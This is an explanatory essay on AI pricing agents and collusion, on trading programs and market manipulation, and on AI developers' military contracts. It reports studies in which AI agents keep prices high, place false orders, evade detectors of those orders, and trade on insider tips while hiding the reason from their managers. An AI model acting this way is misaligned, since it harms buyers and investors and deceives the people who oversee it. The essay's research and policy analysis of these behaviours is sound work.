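In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) put two learning programs in a simulated market for slightly different products to see which outcome they would reach. The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning. Each could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous round, which made 225 possible situations. Each program kept a table of 3,375 entries that estimated the long-run profit from every price in every situation. After each round it adjusted one entry, using the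 profit it had just made and its estimate of future profit. It chose prices at random at first, then relied increasingly on the table.

The pricing programs could not communicate and had no information about demand, but they still earned 70 to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make compared with competition.

High prices alone could have meant that the programs had simply learned badly, so the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and prices usually climbed back within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lost money for the program that made it. This response is milder than the threat in the example because the price war ends. When the researchers made the next round worth only 35% as much as the current one, the extra profit fell to 16% of the monopoly's, about as close to competition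 as the limited choice of prices allowed.

Adding sellers reduced the extra profit but didn't eliminate it. It was 64% of the monopoly's with three sellers and 56% with four. A bigger obstacle is that the programs took about 850,000 rounds to settle in a typical setting, or 97 years if they changed prices once an hour, though prices began to rise much earlier. A rival could also exploit a program while it was still experimenting.

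### Language models do it faster

Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents built on such models set prices in much the same market. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit, showed it past prices and its own sales, and let it keep notes from one round to the next. They did not mention collusion or tell either agent that its rival was a machine. Within 300 rounds, prices were well above the competitive level. A later version of the paper reports the same result with GPT-5.2.

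The wording of the instructions made a large difference. One version told the agent not to do anything that would undermine profitability. Another pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to a monopoly's. A shop owner could easily write either sentence without thinking about collusion.

Agents with the first version also wrote more often in their notes about avoiding price wars. To test whether those notes affected prices, the researchers restarted a run from an earlier point after replacing an agent's notes with ones that warned against price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices.

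Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the main experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and got a weaker result. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first instruction and 29% with the second.

### What the agent can see

The shops in the example sell identical goods, so a tiny price cut wins every customer. This should make high prices hardest to sustain, and most older learning programs do end up pricing near cost in such markets. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) examined whether language models would too, and found that it depended on how a firm sets them up.

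In one set-up, the agent received the full history of its rival's prices and set a new price every round. When two such agents competed, buyers kept 15% of the available gains from trade. In the other set-up, the agent received a summary of its own results and no rival prices. Every 25 or 50 rounds it gave a range of prices with a probability for each, and a program drew the actual prices from these probabilities. Buyers kept 95% of the gains in this set-up. In the example with the two shops, those shares would correspond to prices of about 18.50 and 10.50.

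The researchers then changed one feature at a time in a market where the products differed slightly. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Either hiding the rival's prices or summarising the history roughly halved the price rise. So prices depended on the information the agents received and not on the form of their answers, although there were only five runs of each version and some varied widely. Hiding prices matters because an agent can't threaten to punish a price cut it can't see. Nearly all the agents' notes discussed the rival when they had full histories and could see its prices, but almost none did when they had summaries and its prices were hidden.

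Hiding prices from rivals doesn't always protect buyers. In one run, an agent that saw everything kept returning to a high price, and an agent that couldn't see its rival learned from its own sales that it could also charge a high price. Prices moved up and down but stayed well above cost, and the agent with less information took 71% of the profit. Shops also have to show their prices to customers, so rivals can usually find them.

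### Do different programs get in each other's way?

These experiments mostly pair an agent with a copy of itself, but real competitors will often buy different software. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether prices stay high when the agents differ. It used agents built on DeepSeek-R1 and made some patient and others short-sighted by telling them how far ahead to maximise profit.

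| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that is still learning | 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The example predicts the fall with a short-sighted seller, since that seller cares too little about the next round for a threat to work. The difference in model size hardly mattered because the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

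*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) finds that a variety of models offers less protection. Its experiment gave four sellers in a market the cheapest models from four companies. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude's agents captured 79% of the extra profit a monopoly would earn, Gemini's 72% and DeepSeek's 24%. OpenAI's agents captured none, but customers did not benefit, because the agents let prices drift above the monopoly level and so many people stopped buying that the sellers earned less.

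Mixed markets were not significantly less collusive on average than uniform ones. Two Gemini and two Claude agents together captured 92%, more than either model did alone. A market with one agent from each company was close to competitive, but Lee compared enough mixtures that this result could also be due to chance.

The two studies are compatible. A variety of models brings high prices down when it includes a seller that can't or won't keep its own prices high, but not when the different models happen to sustain high prices together. A regulator who relied on variety would have to know which models were in the market. The number of sellers isn't a dependable safeguard either. Keppo and colleagues found that little of the effect on prices remained with five agents, but in one of Bichler and colleagues' runs, four agents held the highest permitted price from round 74 onwards.

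### Reading the agents' reasoning

Language models write out reasoning before they answer. This might be useful to regulators, since human managers in a cartel would not give an inspector such a record. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) examined how useful it is by comparing what each model wrote about the causes of its prices with what statistical tests showed had influenced them. They used nine models in markets with two sellers and eight of those nine in markets with three.

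Accurate reasoning was not associated with competitive prices. GPT-5's account of the causes was the most accurate, but it still charged more than the competitive price. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most collusive model, gave a less accurate account, but its output openly stated an intention to cooperate.

Lee and Park conclude that reading the models' reasoning can't be the only safeguard. They are right, but their results are more encouraging than that conclusion suggests. The Claude models' intentions were plain in their reasoning, and the open models, most of which priced below the competitive level, never used cooperative language. A regulator could learn something from the reasoning if it also looked at the prices. Acting on that evidence would be harder, because a note about avoiding a price war is not an agreement with anyone.

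### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report their prices and automatic pricing software became widely available in 2017. Clark and Ershov (2023) summarise their study with Stephanie Assad and Lei Xu in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*.

Stations don't announce that they have bought pricing software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, and how it reacted to oil prices and the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed sharply within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017, when the suppliers were promoting their products.

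Stations that adopted the software might have differed from others in ways that affect profits regardless of the software. For instance, a station that expected a good year might have been more willing to buy it. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted to predict whether each of its stations would, because a brand's policy is less likely to reflect local conditions at any one station.

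Adoption raised margins, the difference between price and cost, by about 15% on average. The effect was much stronger where a station had competitors than where it had none. In areas with only two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% if all of them adopted, compared with areas where none did. A draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) reports that in two-station areas, margins rose only if both stations adopted. (An even earlier version by Assad put the figures at 9% and 28%, which some articles still quote.)

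A 40% higher margin raises the price by much less than 40%. If a station makes 8 cents on a litre, the increase is 3.2 cents, or €1.60 on a 50-litre tank. A station that sells 3 million litres a year would make an extra €96,000.

If the software only forecast demand better, a station should have gained from it even if its rival hadn't adopted it, and a station with no rivals should have gained as much as any other. The observed pattern fits softer competition better. Where all the stations had adopted the software, they also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match a rise, which fits softer competition too. Still, the researchers never saw the software's code or a list of its users. They also couldn't tell whether neighbouring stations had the same supplier, which matters a great deal legally.

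### RealPage and rents

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. By 2023, tenants had filed more than 20 lawsuits against it. The US Justice Department and eight states sued in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave RealPage private information about their rents and leases, which its software used to recommend rents to all of them. In December 2024, White House economists estimated that such software cost tenants in the affected flats about $70 a month on average. Their estimate is based on an economic model in which the software's users coordinate their prices. RealPage denied wrongdoing and pointed out that landlords could reject its recommendations.

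In November 2025, the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage. Its software could no longer use competitors' private data to recommend rents, and any private data used to train it would have to be at least a year old. RealPage would also have to change features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents, and accept a court-appointed monitor. It would pay no fine and admit no wrongdoing. By October 2025, 26 landlords that used RealPage had agreed to pay over $141 million to settle tenants' claims, also without admitting wrongdoing.

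The experiments give some support to rules that stop landlords from pooling private data, since Keppo and colleagues found much lower prices when one agent had less data than the other. But the German petrol stations needed no private data, because the law required them to publish their prices. Rules against pooling private data would not stop software that tracks public prices.

### Why the law looks for an agreement

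The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade. Two managers who agree to keep prices high break this law whether or not they use software to do it. If they each give private data to the same software supplier, knowing that the other does too, a court may decide that they have conspired through the supplier, as the Justice Department argued in the RealPage case. But if each buys separate software and the two programs learn to keep prices high, the managers have not made an agreement.

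The law has good reasons to require an agreement. High prices may come from high costs or strong demand, and outsiders struggle to tell these from collusion. It is also hard to say what an innocent seller should have done differently, since a court can order two station owners not to phone each other but can hardly order them not to look at each other's prices. Because of this requirement, Clark and Ershov note, most countries' laws would allow a firm to adopt pricing software on its own initiative.

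Competitors don't necessarily break antitrust law by buying the same pricing software. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had bought the same software, which did not pool their confidential data.

New York and California changed their laws in October 2025. New York now forbids landlords from setting rents with software that collects information from several owners and recommends what to charge. Tenants don't need to prove that the landlords conspired, but the law covers only housing. California's law applies to every industry. It covers pricing tools that two or more firms use and that draw on competitors' data. Firms may not use such a tool as part of a conspiracy, and no one may coerce another firm into following the tool's recommendations. The law also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a complaint no longer has to allege facts that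 tend to rule out independent decisions.

Legislators wrote both laws with companies like RealPage in mind. Neither clearly covers two shops whose separate agents track each other's public prices. In California, a plaintiff could start such a case more easily but would still have to prove a conspiracy or coercion to win.

One alternative is to regulate how the software behaves. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could forbid particular pricing rules, such as punishing every price cut, because these rules are written in the software's code. That works less well for language models, whose code contains no explicit rule for punishing price cuts. Authorities could instead test a system in simulated markets before firms use it. Bichler and colleagues warn that such tests would have to vary the rivals, the instructions and the information the agent receives, since the same model can be competitive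 in one set-up and not in another.

Penalties might work without proof of how the prices came about. In Garra's study, DeepSeek agents given the profit-minded instruction charged prices 57% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. A warning that someone was monitoring the market reduced this to 24%. Deducting expected damages proportional to the overcharge from the agents' profits reduced it to 8%, even though they never learned the formula. Adding a third seller that set random prices near the old competitive level pushed prices below the new competitive level that its entry created. The exact figures are uncertain because each version was run only seven times. Calculating the damages also required knowing the exact competitive price, which no court knows.

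In the meantime, officials can at least refuse to accept ignorance as an excuse. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official, as telling antitrust lawyers in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

### Who gets the money

The software's users gain most directly. A petrol station that makes an extra €96,000 a year could pay a high price for its software and still be better off.

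The software's seller can claim part of that gain, and it has a reason to sell to competing stations. Harrington (2024) notes that petrol prices can change several times a day, which gives a specialist a good chance of improving on a station's own methods. One specialist, a2i Systems, supplied many German stations. If margins in a two-station area rise only when both stations adopt the software, the second sale makes the first station's software more valuable. A supplier that only wants satisfied customers would then do best by signing up every station in town, even if nobody at the company thinks about collusion.

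The developer of the underlying model earns very little when shops use it to set prices. In Lee's experiment, a reply from the most expensive model cost about a twentieth of a cent. A shop that asked it for a new price every hour would pay roughly $5 a year for the replies, plus a charge for the text it sent. As with influence firms, the developer has little reason to seek the harmful use or to pay to prevent it, and here the paying customer may like the high prices.

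Firms can end up with collusion without wanting it. They may buy an agent because it competes well. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, the agents that saw only summaries took more than 70% of the profit when competing against older learning programs, mainly by undercutting them. A firm could also try several models and keep the one that earns the most without asking why it does.

Prices might even fall if sellers shop around for the most profitable AI model. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini's agents did the most to raise the price but earned less than Claude's or DeepSeek's, which charged slightly less and won more customers. A seller who noticed this would switch to DeepSeek. If all four sellers switched, they would capture 24% of the extra profit a monopoly would earn, compared with 72% if all four used Gemini.

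## Could trading software learn to manipulate financial markets?

Drivers lose money when petrol stations keep prices high, but they still know what petrol costs. Manipulating a share price misleads the investors, lenders and managers who use it to judge what a company is worth. The price is useful to them because informed traders push it towards the right level, and manipulation moves it away from what those traders know. Manipulation also reduces liquidity, the ability to buy or sell quickly without moving the price much, because honest traders who fear being cheated stay away or demand better terms.

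*Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) defines market manipulation as practices intended to distort a price temporarily, regardless of the real supply, demand or value. A trader who places false orders offers to buy or sell without intending to trade, so that others misjudge demand. An insider trader uses important non-public information that he has no right to trade on. The law usually treats insider trading as a separate offence from manipulation, but it also drives honest traders away. Traders collude when they hold back from competing so that they all earn more.

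### Programs that learn to hold back

Suppose a share trades at $100 and two traders both know it is worth $112. Every 100 shares they buy pushes the price up by $1, and they pay the final price for all of them. If each trader tries only to maximize its own profit, each buys 400 shares, the price rises to $108 and each makes $1,600. If each buys only 300, the price stops at $106 and each makes $1,800. The people who sold to them lose $3,600 instead of $3,200, and everybody else sees a price that is $6 too low instead of $4. But each trader has an incentive to buy more, because one that bought 450 while the other bought 300 would make $2,025.

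In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether trading programs would learn this kind of restraint by themselves. Two programs were given an asset's true value and learned how much to trade by the same trial-and-error method as the pricing programs of Calvano and colleagues. A simulated dealer set the price after seeing total orders, which included random trades by uninformed traders. Other investors ignored the news, buying when the price was low and selling when it was high. The programs could not communicate.

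When there was little random trading, the programs captured about three quarters of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make. As in the example, a cartel of two in such a market raises its members' profits by only about an eighth, so the programs' profits were about 10% above the competitive level.

They kept this up by punishing deviation, much as pricing programs do. Neither could see the other's orders, but both stored the last price. The researchers forced one program to trade more heavily for one round, and that program made money at the other's expense. In the next round both traded heavily, and both earned less than usual. When the researchers removed the last price from the programs' memory, the extra profit disappeared.

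When there is a lot of random trading, a program can't tell from the price what its rival has done, so punishment can't work. The programs still held back, because they had learned badly. A program that trades heavily will sometimes lose a great deal because the random traders pushed the price the same way. It then gives heavy trading a very low rating and rarely tries it again, so the rating is never corrected. Good luck has no such lasting effect, because the program repeats a trade that did well and soon corrects its rating. Both programs therefore become too cautious, and each profits from the other's caution. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

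Under either mechanism, more collusion made prices less accurate and the market less liquid. A regulator would find it hard to prevent both mechanisms, because limiting what programs can remember might stop the punishment but could make the biased learning worse.

These simple programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. Real firms can shorten that process by training programs in simulated markets, as hedge funds often do, but the programs may then meet rivals unlike those they trained against. Collusion generally weakened as the researchers added traders, and *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) describes another model in which prices became fully competitive with five or more traders.

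Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because the programs had no agreement and no intent. He has a point about blame, since even a trader acting alone buys less than they could to avoid revealing what they know, and nobody calls that cheating. But the label doesn't change how much the people on the other side of the trade lose.

### False orders and false signals

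Programs can also learn more familiar kinds of manipulation. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a simulated market in which researchers told a trading program only to maximise profit. Whenever it could place and cancel orders, it learned to place false ones. In another simulation, a program learned to disguise its false orders as a dealer's ordinary business. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports that another profit-seeking program learned to distort a financial benchmark, a published figure used to set payments in other contracts.

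This doesn't require much intelligence, only trial and error and a reward based solely on profit. The programs' designers could subtract a penalty for deception from the reward, but they would have to anticipate the deception first. The programs also traded against simulated traders, and real ones may learn to ignore suspicious orders.

More capable programs might manipulate markets together. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes newer research by Dou and Goldstein on how informed AI traders could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy because prices are rising.

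### A tip about a merger

Language models have learned that insider trading is illegal, but they may do it anyway. In a 2023 demonstration, Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deception, had GPT-4 play an investment manager under pressure to perform (Fortune, 2023). The model received an inside tip, traded on it and hid the reason from its manager, although nobody had told it to lie.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that the result doesn't show that the model formed an intention to deceive, because the experimenters supplied its role and goal. Different instructions also greatly changed how often the model made the trade. The criticism is fair for claims about the model's intentions, but it matters less to a stock exchange, because a bank would also give its trading agent a role and a profit target.

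*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the scenario with seven open models from 2024 and 2025. Either one agent did the whole job or three shared it, with one gathering information, one recommending a strategy and one deciding. Another AI model judged the results.

| | One agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Hid the reason in its report, if it traded | 90.8% | 91.4% |
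| Kept hiding it when asked directly, if it had hidden it | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all of these, out of all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Teams were about as likely as single agents to lie after trading on the tip, but far more likely to make the trade. When the firm's survival was at stake, they did so in 95.6% of runs. Part of the reason may be the agents' job descriptions. The first agent was told to pass on relevant public and private signals, which comes close to asking it to share the tip.

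Onyame and colleagues trained the models on general examples of honesty, none of them about insider trading. The share of team runs that ended in sustained deception fell from 62% to 30%. Adding a second stage, in which a smaller honest model guided each model's answers, reduced the share to 15%.

Some developers seem to have solved this problem. *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior* tested seven models on the same scenario, with 300 trials for each change of wording. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and an open OpenAI model refused to make the trade. Models from DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba often made it, and trivial changes in wording affected how often they did. The models that refused may have done so partly because they were familiar with the scenario, which has been public since 2023. Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026.

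Developers have a commercial reason to train models to refuse, because banks are valuable customers and don't want an agent that commits crimes in their name and then lies to their managers. But a trader who wants such an agent can still download one of the models that often made the trade.

### If turmoil pays

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warned that trading models might learn that market stress increases their profits and then act to make stress more likely. It added that collusion or other manipulation could emerge without the human manager intending it or knowing about it.

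A hypothetical example shows how a trading program could learn to manipulate markets. Suppose it makes $1 million on a calm day and $5 million on a turbulent one, and 5% of days are turbulent. If some way of trading costs it $200,000 a day but raises the chance of turbulence to 15%, its average daily profit rises by $400,000 before that cost and $200,000 after it. The extra profit is enough to reinforce the behaviour, even if the program doesn't understand what a crisis is. Pension funds forced to sell at bad prices would bear much of the harm.

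No trading program has been publicly shown to have taught itself to manipulate a real market. The OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, treats the danger as plausible future harm. The lack of known cases is only modestly reassuring, because firms keep their trading code secret and order records don't show whether a person or a program devised the strategy.

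AI traders may also have had few opportunities so far. In April 2025 the Bank of England thought that autonomous AI trading was not yet widespread. Human traders still called it "a long way off" in November 2026 (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*), though they have an obvious interest in thinking so. Specialised trading software is a more likely source of manipulation than general-purpose language models, which don't trade especially well. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), all six models made less than a simple trend-following rule, and the shares they chose did no better than random ones from the same industries.

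Regulators have become more concerned, but so far they have mostly studied the problem. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, according to Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By April 2026 the Bank was simulating AI agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). It was looking mainly at herding, in which many firms trade the same way at once.

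In a June speech, the Bank of England's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, said that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" (quoted in FStech, *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*). The Bank is also exploring "kill switches" to shut down trading programs in an emergency (Computer Weekly, *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns*, 2026). A kill switch could stop a crash but would do little about two programs that quietly hold back for years. In November, Hall warned that trading agents could collude and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

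The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, scheduled a forum for 28 October 2026 to discuss whether and how its rules apply when autonomous agents trade for somebody, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026). The agency's chairman says it is building AI to police markets, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*.

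### Nobody meant to do it

Honest traders often cancel orders, for instance when the price has moved. The American ban on false orders, in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, therefore applies only to orders placed "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution".

Prosecutors can prove intent when a person designed the scheme. In 2015 a Chicago jury convicted Michael Coscia, a futures trader who had used software to place false orders. The programmer who wrote the software for him testified at the trial. If a program discovers the same trick while learning to maximise profit, there may be no human instructions to use as evidence of intent. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, the lawyer Joseph Hall asks whether anything could substitute for proof of intent when no person is behind a financial crime. The title refers to an attack in which OpenAI's agents hacked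 another company without human instruction.

One answer is to judge conduct by its effect. The EU's civil rules on market abuse cover orders that are likely to give a misleading signal, so a regulator doesn't have to prove intent. The drawback is that honest traders sometimes give misleading signals too.

Another answer is to hold managers responsible for what their programs do. According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall warned in 2024 that heads of trading would be held responsible. This works best if managers also have a duty to test and monitor the programs, because managers who are liable only for manipulation they know about have a reason not to look for it.

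Insider trading by a language model may be easier to prove, because the model sometimes writes down what it is doing. One model that Onyame and colleagues tested wrote privately that it had used inside information and needed a deceptive answer, then told its manager that its algorithms had spotted the opportunity. Collusion through caution is the hardest to prosecute, because each program only trades less than it could, and competition law generally requires an agreement.

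### Victims who can fight back

Private parties have much stronger motives and better tools for policing markets than for policing elections. In the invented election contract, each voter lost $2, which is too little to organise over, but a trading firm that loses $5 million to false orders can afford to investigate and employs people who know how. Brokers lose clients who think the market is rigged, and exchanges lose the fees those clients would have paid. An exchange can see every order on its own market and which member sent it, and it can fine or expel that member. CME Group, which runs some of the exchanges Coscia used, fined him and his firm $800,000 in 2013, two years before his conviction.

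Policing can reduce the harm even when it doesn't catch everyone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites an experiment by Wang and Wellman in which a program adapted its false orders to evade better and better detectors. The program evaded them, but its orders became less effective at moving the price.

An exchange's motives are still mixed, because it earns fees from the manipulator as well as the victims, and a very active trading firm may be one of its best customers. Turbulent days usually bring more trading, so an exchange may also earn more during the kind of stress that worries the Bank of England. And if a program distorts a price on one exchange to profit on another, each exchange sees only part of what happens.

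Private policing is weakest against the collusion that Dou and colleagues found. In their simulations the dealers, who watch orders most closely, broke even, so they had no reason to complain. When there was little random trading, nearly all the losses fell on the investors who ignored the news, a group that could include ordinary people trading on price charts. Each would lose a little on each trade and see nothing suspicious.

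Some financial firms build their own models, so the firm that trains the software may also trade with it. A firm that does both keeps all the profit from any manipulation, whereas a developer that sells a model to an influence firm or a shop gets only a small fee.

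## Why do AI companies supply militaries?

The Pentagon has a budget of about a trillion dollars a year, so it could pay AI developers far more than any influence firm or petrol station could. Judging by the contracts whose size is public, it has so far paid them little by the companies' standards. The companies probably want something besides current revenue, such as future sales, political goodwill or protection from a government that could hurt them. They may also believe that democracies need the technology.

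### A day and a half of revenue

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The companies may receive less, because the total depends on options the Pentagon is free not to use (Breaking Defense, *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*, 2025). Anthropic described its agreement as lasting two years, so its payments would average at most $100 million a year.

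The *Wall Street Journal* put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion in late November 2026. The full $200 million award is 0.4% of that. Even in June 2025, when OpenAI won the award, it was only 2% of annualised revenue.

This comparison leaves out the agreements announced in May 2026, under which eight companies are putting AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon did not publish the value of the agreements. They could be worth much more than the 2025 awards, although eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* describes Google's classified access as an amendment to its existing $200 million contract.

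Future sales are a better financial reason to supply militaries. If the Pentagon spent 1% of its budget on AI models, a company that won a third of that business would receive $3.3 billion a year, nearly 7% of OpenAI's current revenue. Early suppliers also get security approvals that later rivals have to wait for. OpenAI and xAI used their 2025 Pentagon contracts to launch units that sell to government.

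Governments are also attractive customers because they rarely go bankrupt. A developer can count on the government to keep buying AI, but not necessarily from the same company, because the Pentagon is trying not to depend on any one supplier and, with eight of them, can replace one fairly easily.

### Favour, fear and conviction

Political goodwill may be worth more than the contracts. Suppose a developer has finished a $20 billion data centre, financed at 6% a year, and is waiting for permission to connect it to the grid. If a friendly official gets it connected a month sooner, the developer saves about $100 million in financing costs. Anthropic's agreement would pay about that much a year if it reached its ceiling, but Anthropic would have to do work for the money.

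OpenAI (2024) first set out its approach to national security in response to a White House memorandum. It offered to help the government and praised the memorandum's support for chips, power and data centres. A developer that needs official help with electricity has a reason to help the government, though the statement doesn't show that OpenAI made its offer in exchange for that support.

That dependence also makes refusal risky. A government can cancel a developer's civilian contracts or declare it a supply-chain risk, as the Pentagon did to Anthropic in 2026 after a dispute over terms. Seeing this can discourage other developers from refusing, even if no one threatens them.

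AI companies emphasize their convictions when they explain why they supply militaries. In principles published in July 2026, OpenAI argued that the balance of power could shift against democracy if authoritarian states acquire advanced AI and the United States and its allies don't. Its executives may well believe this, but they also have other interests in signing the same contracts, so we can't tell from the contracts which reason moved them.

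Cases where a company turns something down are more informative. In February 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review. Two months later it still signed its classified agreement. Google gave up a chance at a prize but kept the relationship, which fits a company that cares more about its standing with the government than about any single payment. This is only one case, but I expect goodwill and fear to outweigh present revenue for general developers.

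### Firms whose business is defence

Some companies exist to supply militaries and have almost nothing else to sell. Anduril, an American company, builds drones, missiles and the software that controls them. Helsing, a German company, began with military software and now also makes attack drones, some of which it has supplied to Ukraine.

Palantir, which makes software for combining and searching data, has a more mixed business. Fortune (2026) reports that its revenue from the US government, including civilian agencies, grew by 90% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, to roughly $800 million for the quarter. By comparison, OpenAI would get $50 million a quarter if the Pentagon paid the full ceiling of its contract in a single year. But Palantir's sales to American businesses grew by 149% over the same period and overtook its US government sales in the following quarter, according to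 *Palantir’s US commercial revenue tops government for the first time* (Dina, 2026). Palantir can now refuse military work more easily than Anduril or Helsing, though doing so would still be very expensive.

Defence firms also offer general AI developers' models through their military products. Palantir makes the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon uses to combine intelligence and find targets. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) named Maven among the platforms through which staff can use AI models. A developer's model can therefore end up in a targeting system even if the developer has never built a weapon. Whether this is allowed depends on the developer's rules and contracts.

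### From a ban to case-by-case approval

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies explicitly banned military work. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reports that the company then removed the ban without announcing it, as part of a larger rewrite. A spokesman said OpenAI wanted clearer rules and the freedom to discuss some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought the new wording let OpenAI support military operations as long as it didn't develop weapons, narrowly defined.

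By that October, OpenAI was suggesting logistics and translation as suitable uses. In December it announced a partnership with Anduril to help American forces detect and stop hostile drones.

| Date | OpenAI's rule |
|---|---|
| Before 10 January 2024 | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" |
| January 2024 | No harming others, with developing or using weapons as an example |
| October 2025 | No national security use "without our review and approval" |
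| July 2026 | Targeting "not categorically disallowed", but people must exercise appropriate judgement over force |
| November 2026 | No weapons work for ordinary users, with exceptions for approved partners |

OpenAI's newest *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, still bar ordinary customers from using ChatGPT to develop weapons, but they let OpenAI grant a particular partner an exception for a particular use. The company expects these decisions to build up like case law. It has promised to share them with its staff, as far as secrecy permits, and to announce changes to the principles, so outsiders may never learn what OpenAI has allowed a given army to do.

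OpenAI's idea of human judgement is also looser than it sounds. A person need not approve "every discrete system action", provided that people decide what kind of target a system may engage, where, and for how long. A drone that spends an hour hunting tanks by itself inside a marked area might meet this standard, although it would count as an autonomous weapon. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon separately restricts such weapons, and OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) calls the two sets of rules consistent.

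Other developers moved in the same direction. Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies in November 2024, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. The eight companies in the 2026 announcement agreed to "lawful operational use".

According to The Next Web, Google's contract includes a statement that its AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to veto lawful military decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings if the government asks. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Alex Turner, a researcher at Google's AI laboratory, called the statement "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

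### What the models do

Much military use of AI is probably office work. According to the War Department, 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work, in the first five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. Fifty million prompts would average fewer than 40 per person, or about two a week. The department also says the platform has cut many tasks "from months to days", but gives no examples.

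The work can be more sensitive on classified networks. An intelligence analyst could give a model a thousand intercepted messages in three languages and ask which ones mention a particular bridge. A planner could ask for several convoy routes and the main danger on each. In cyber operations, a model can search software for flaws to fix or exploit. For targeting, a model could summarize drone reports, satellite images and phone records for the officer who decides whether to strike a building.

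There is little public evidence about how the models are used in weapons targeting. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the eight companies' models may now run on networks for secret data and on the most highly classified systems. eWeek adds that the military uses such networks for mission planning and weapons targeting, but the announcements don't reveal what the models do on them.

Journalists have described one older targeting system in much more detail. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* reported, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time and that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for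 cross-checking intelligence.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" to give people time to think before an AI weapon acts, Axios reports. Such a rule can prevent the most mechanical approvals, but it can't make anyone examine the evidence, and officers who spent 20 seconds on each name would satisfy it.

### Who can cut off a dangerous army?

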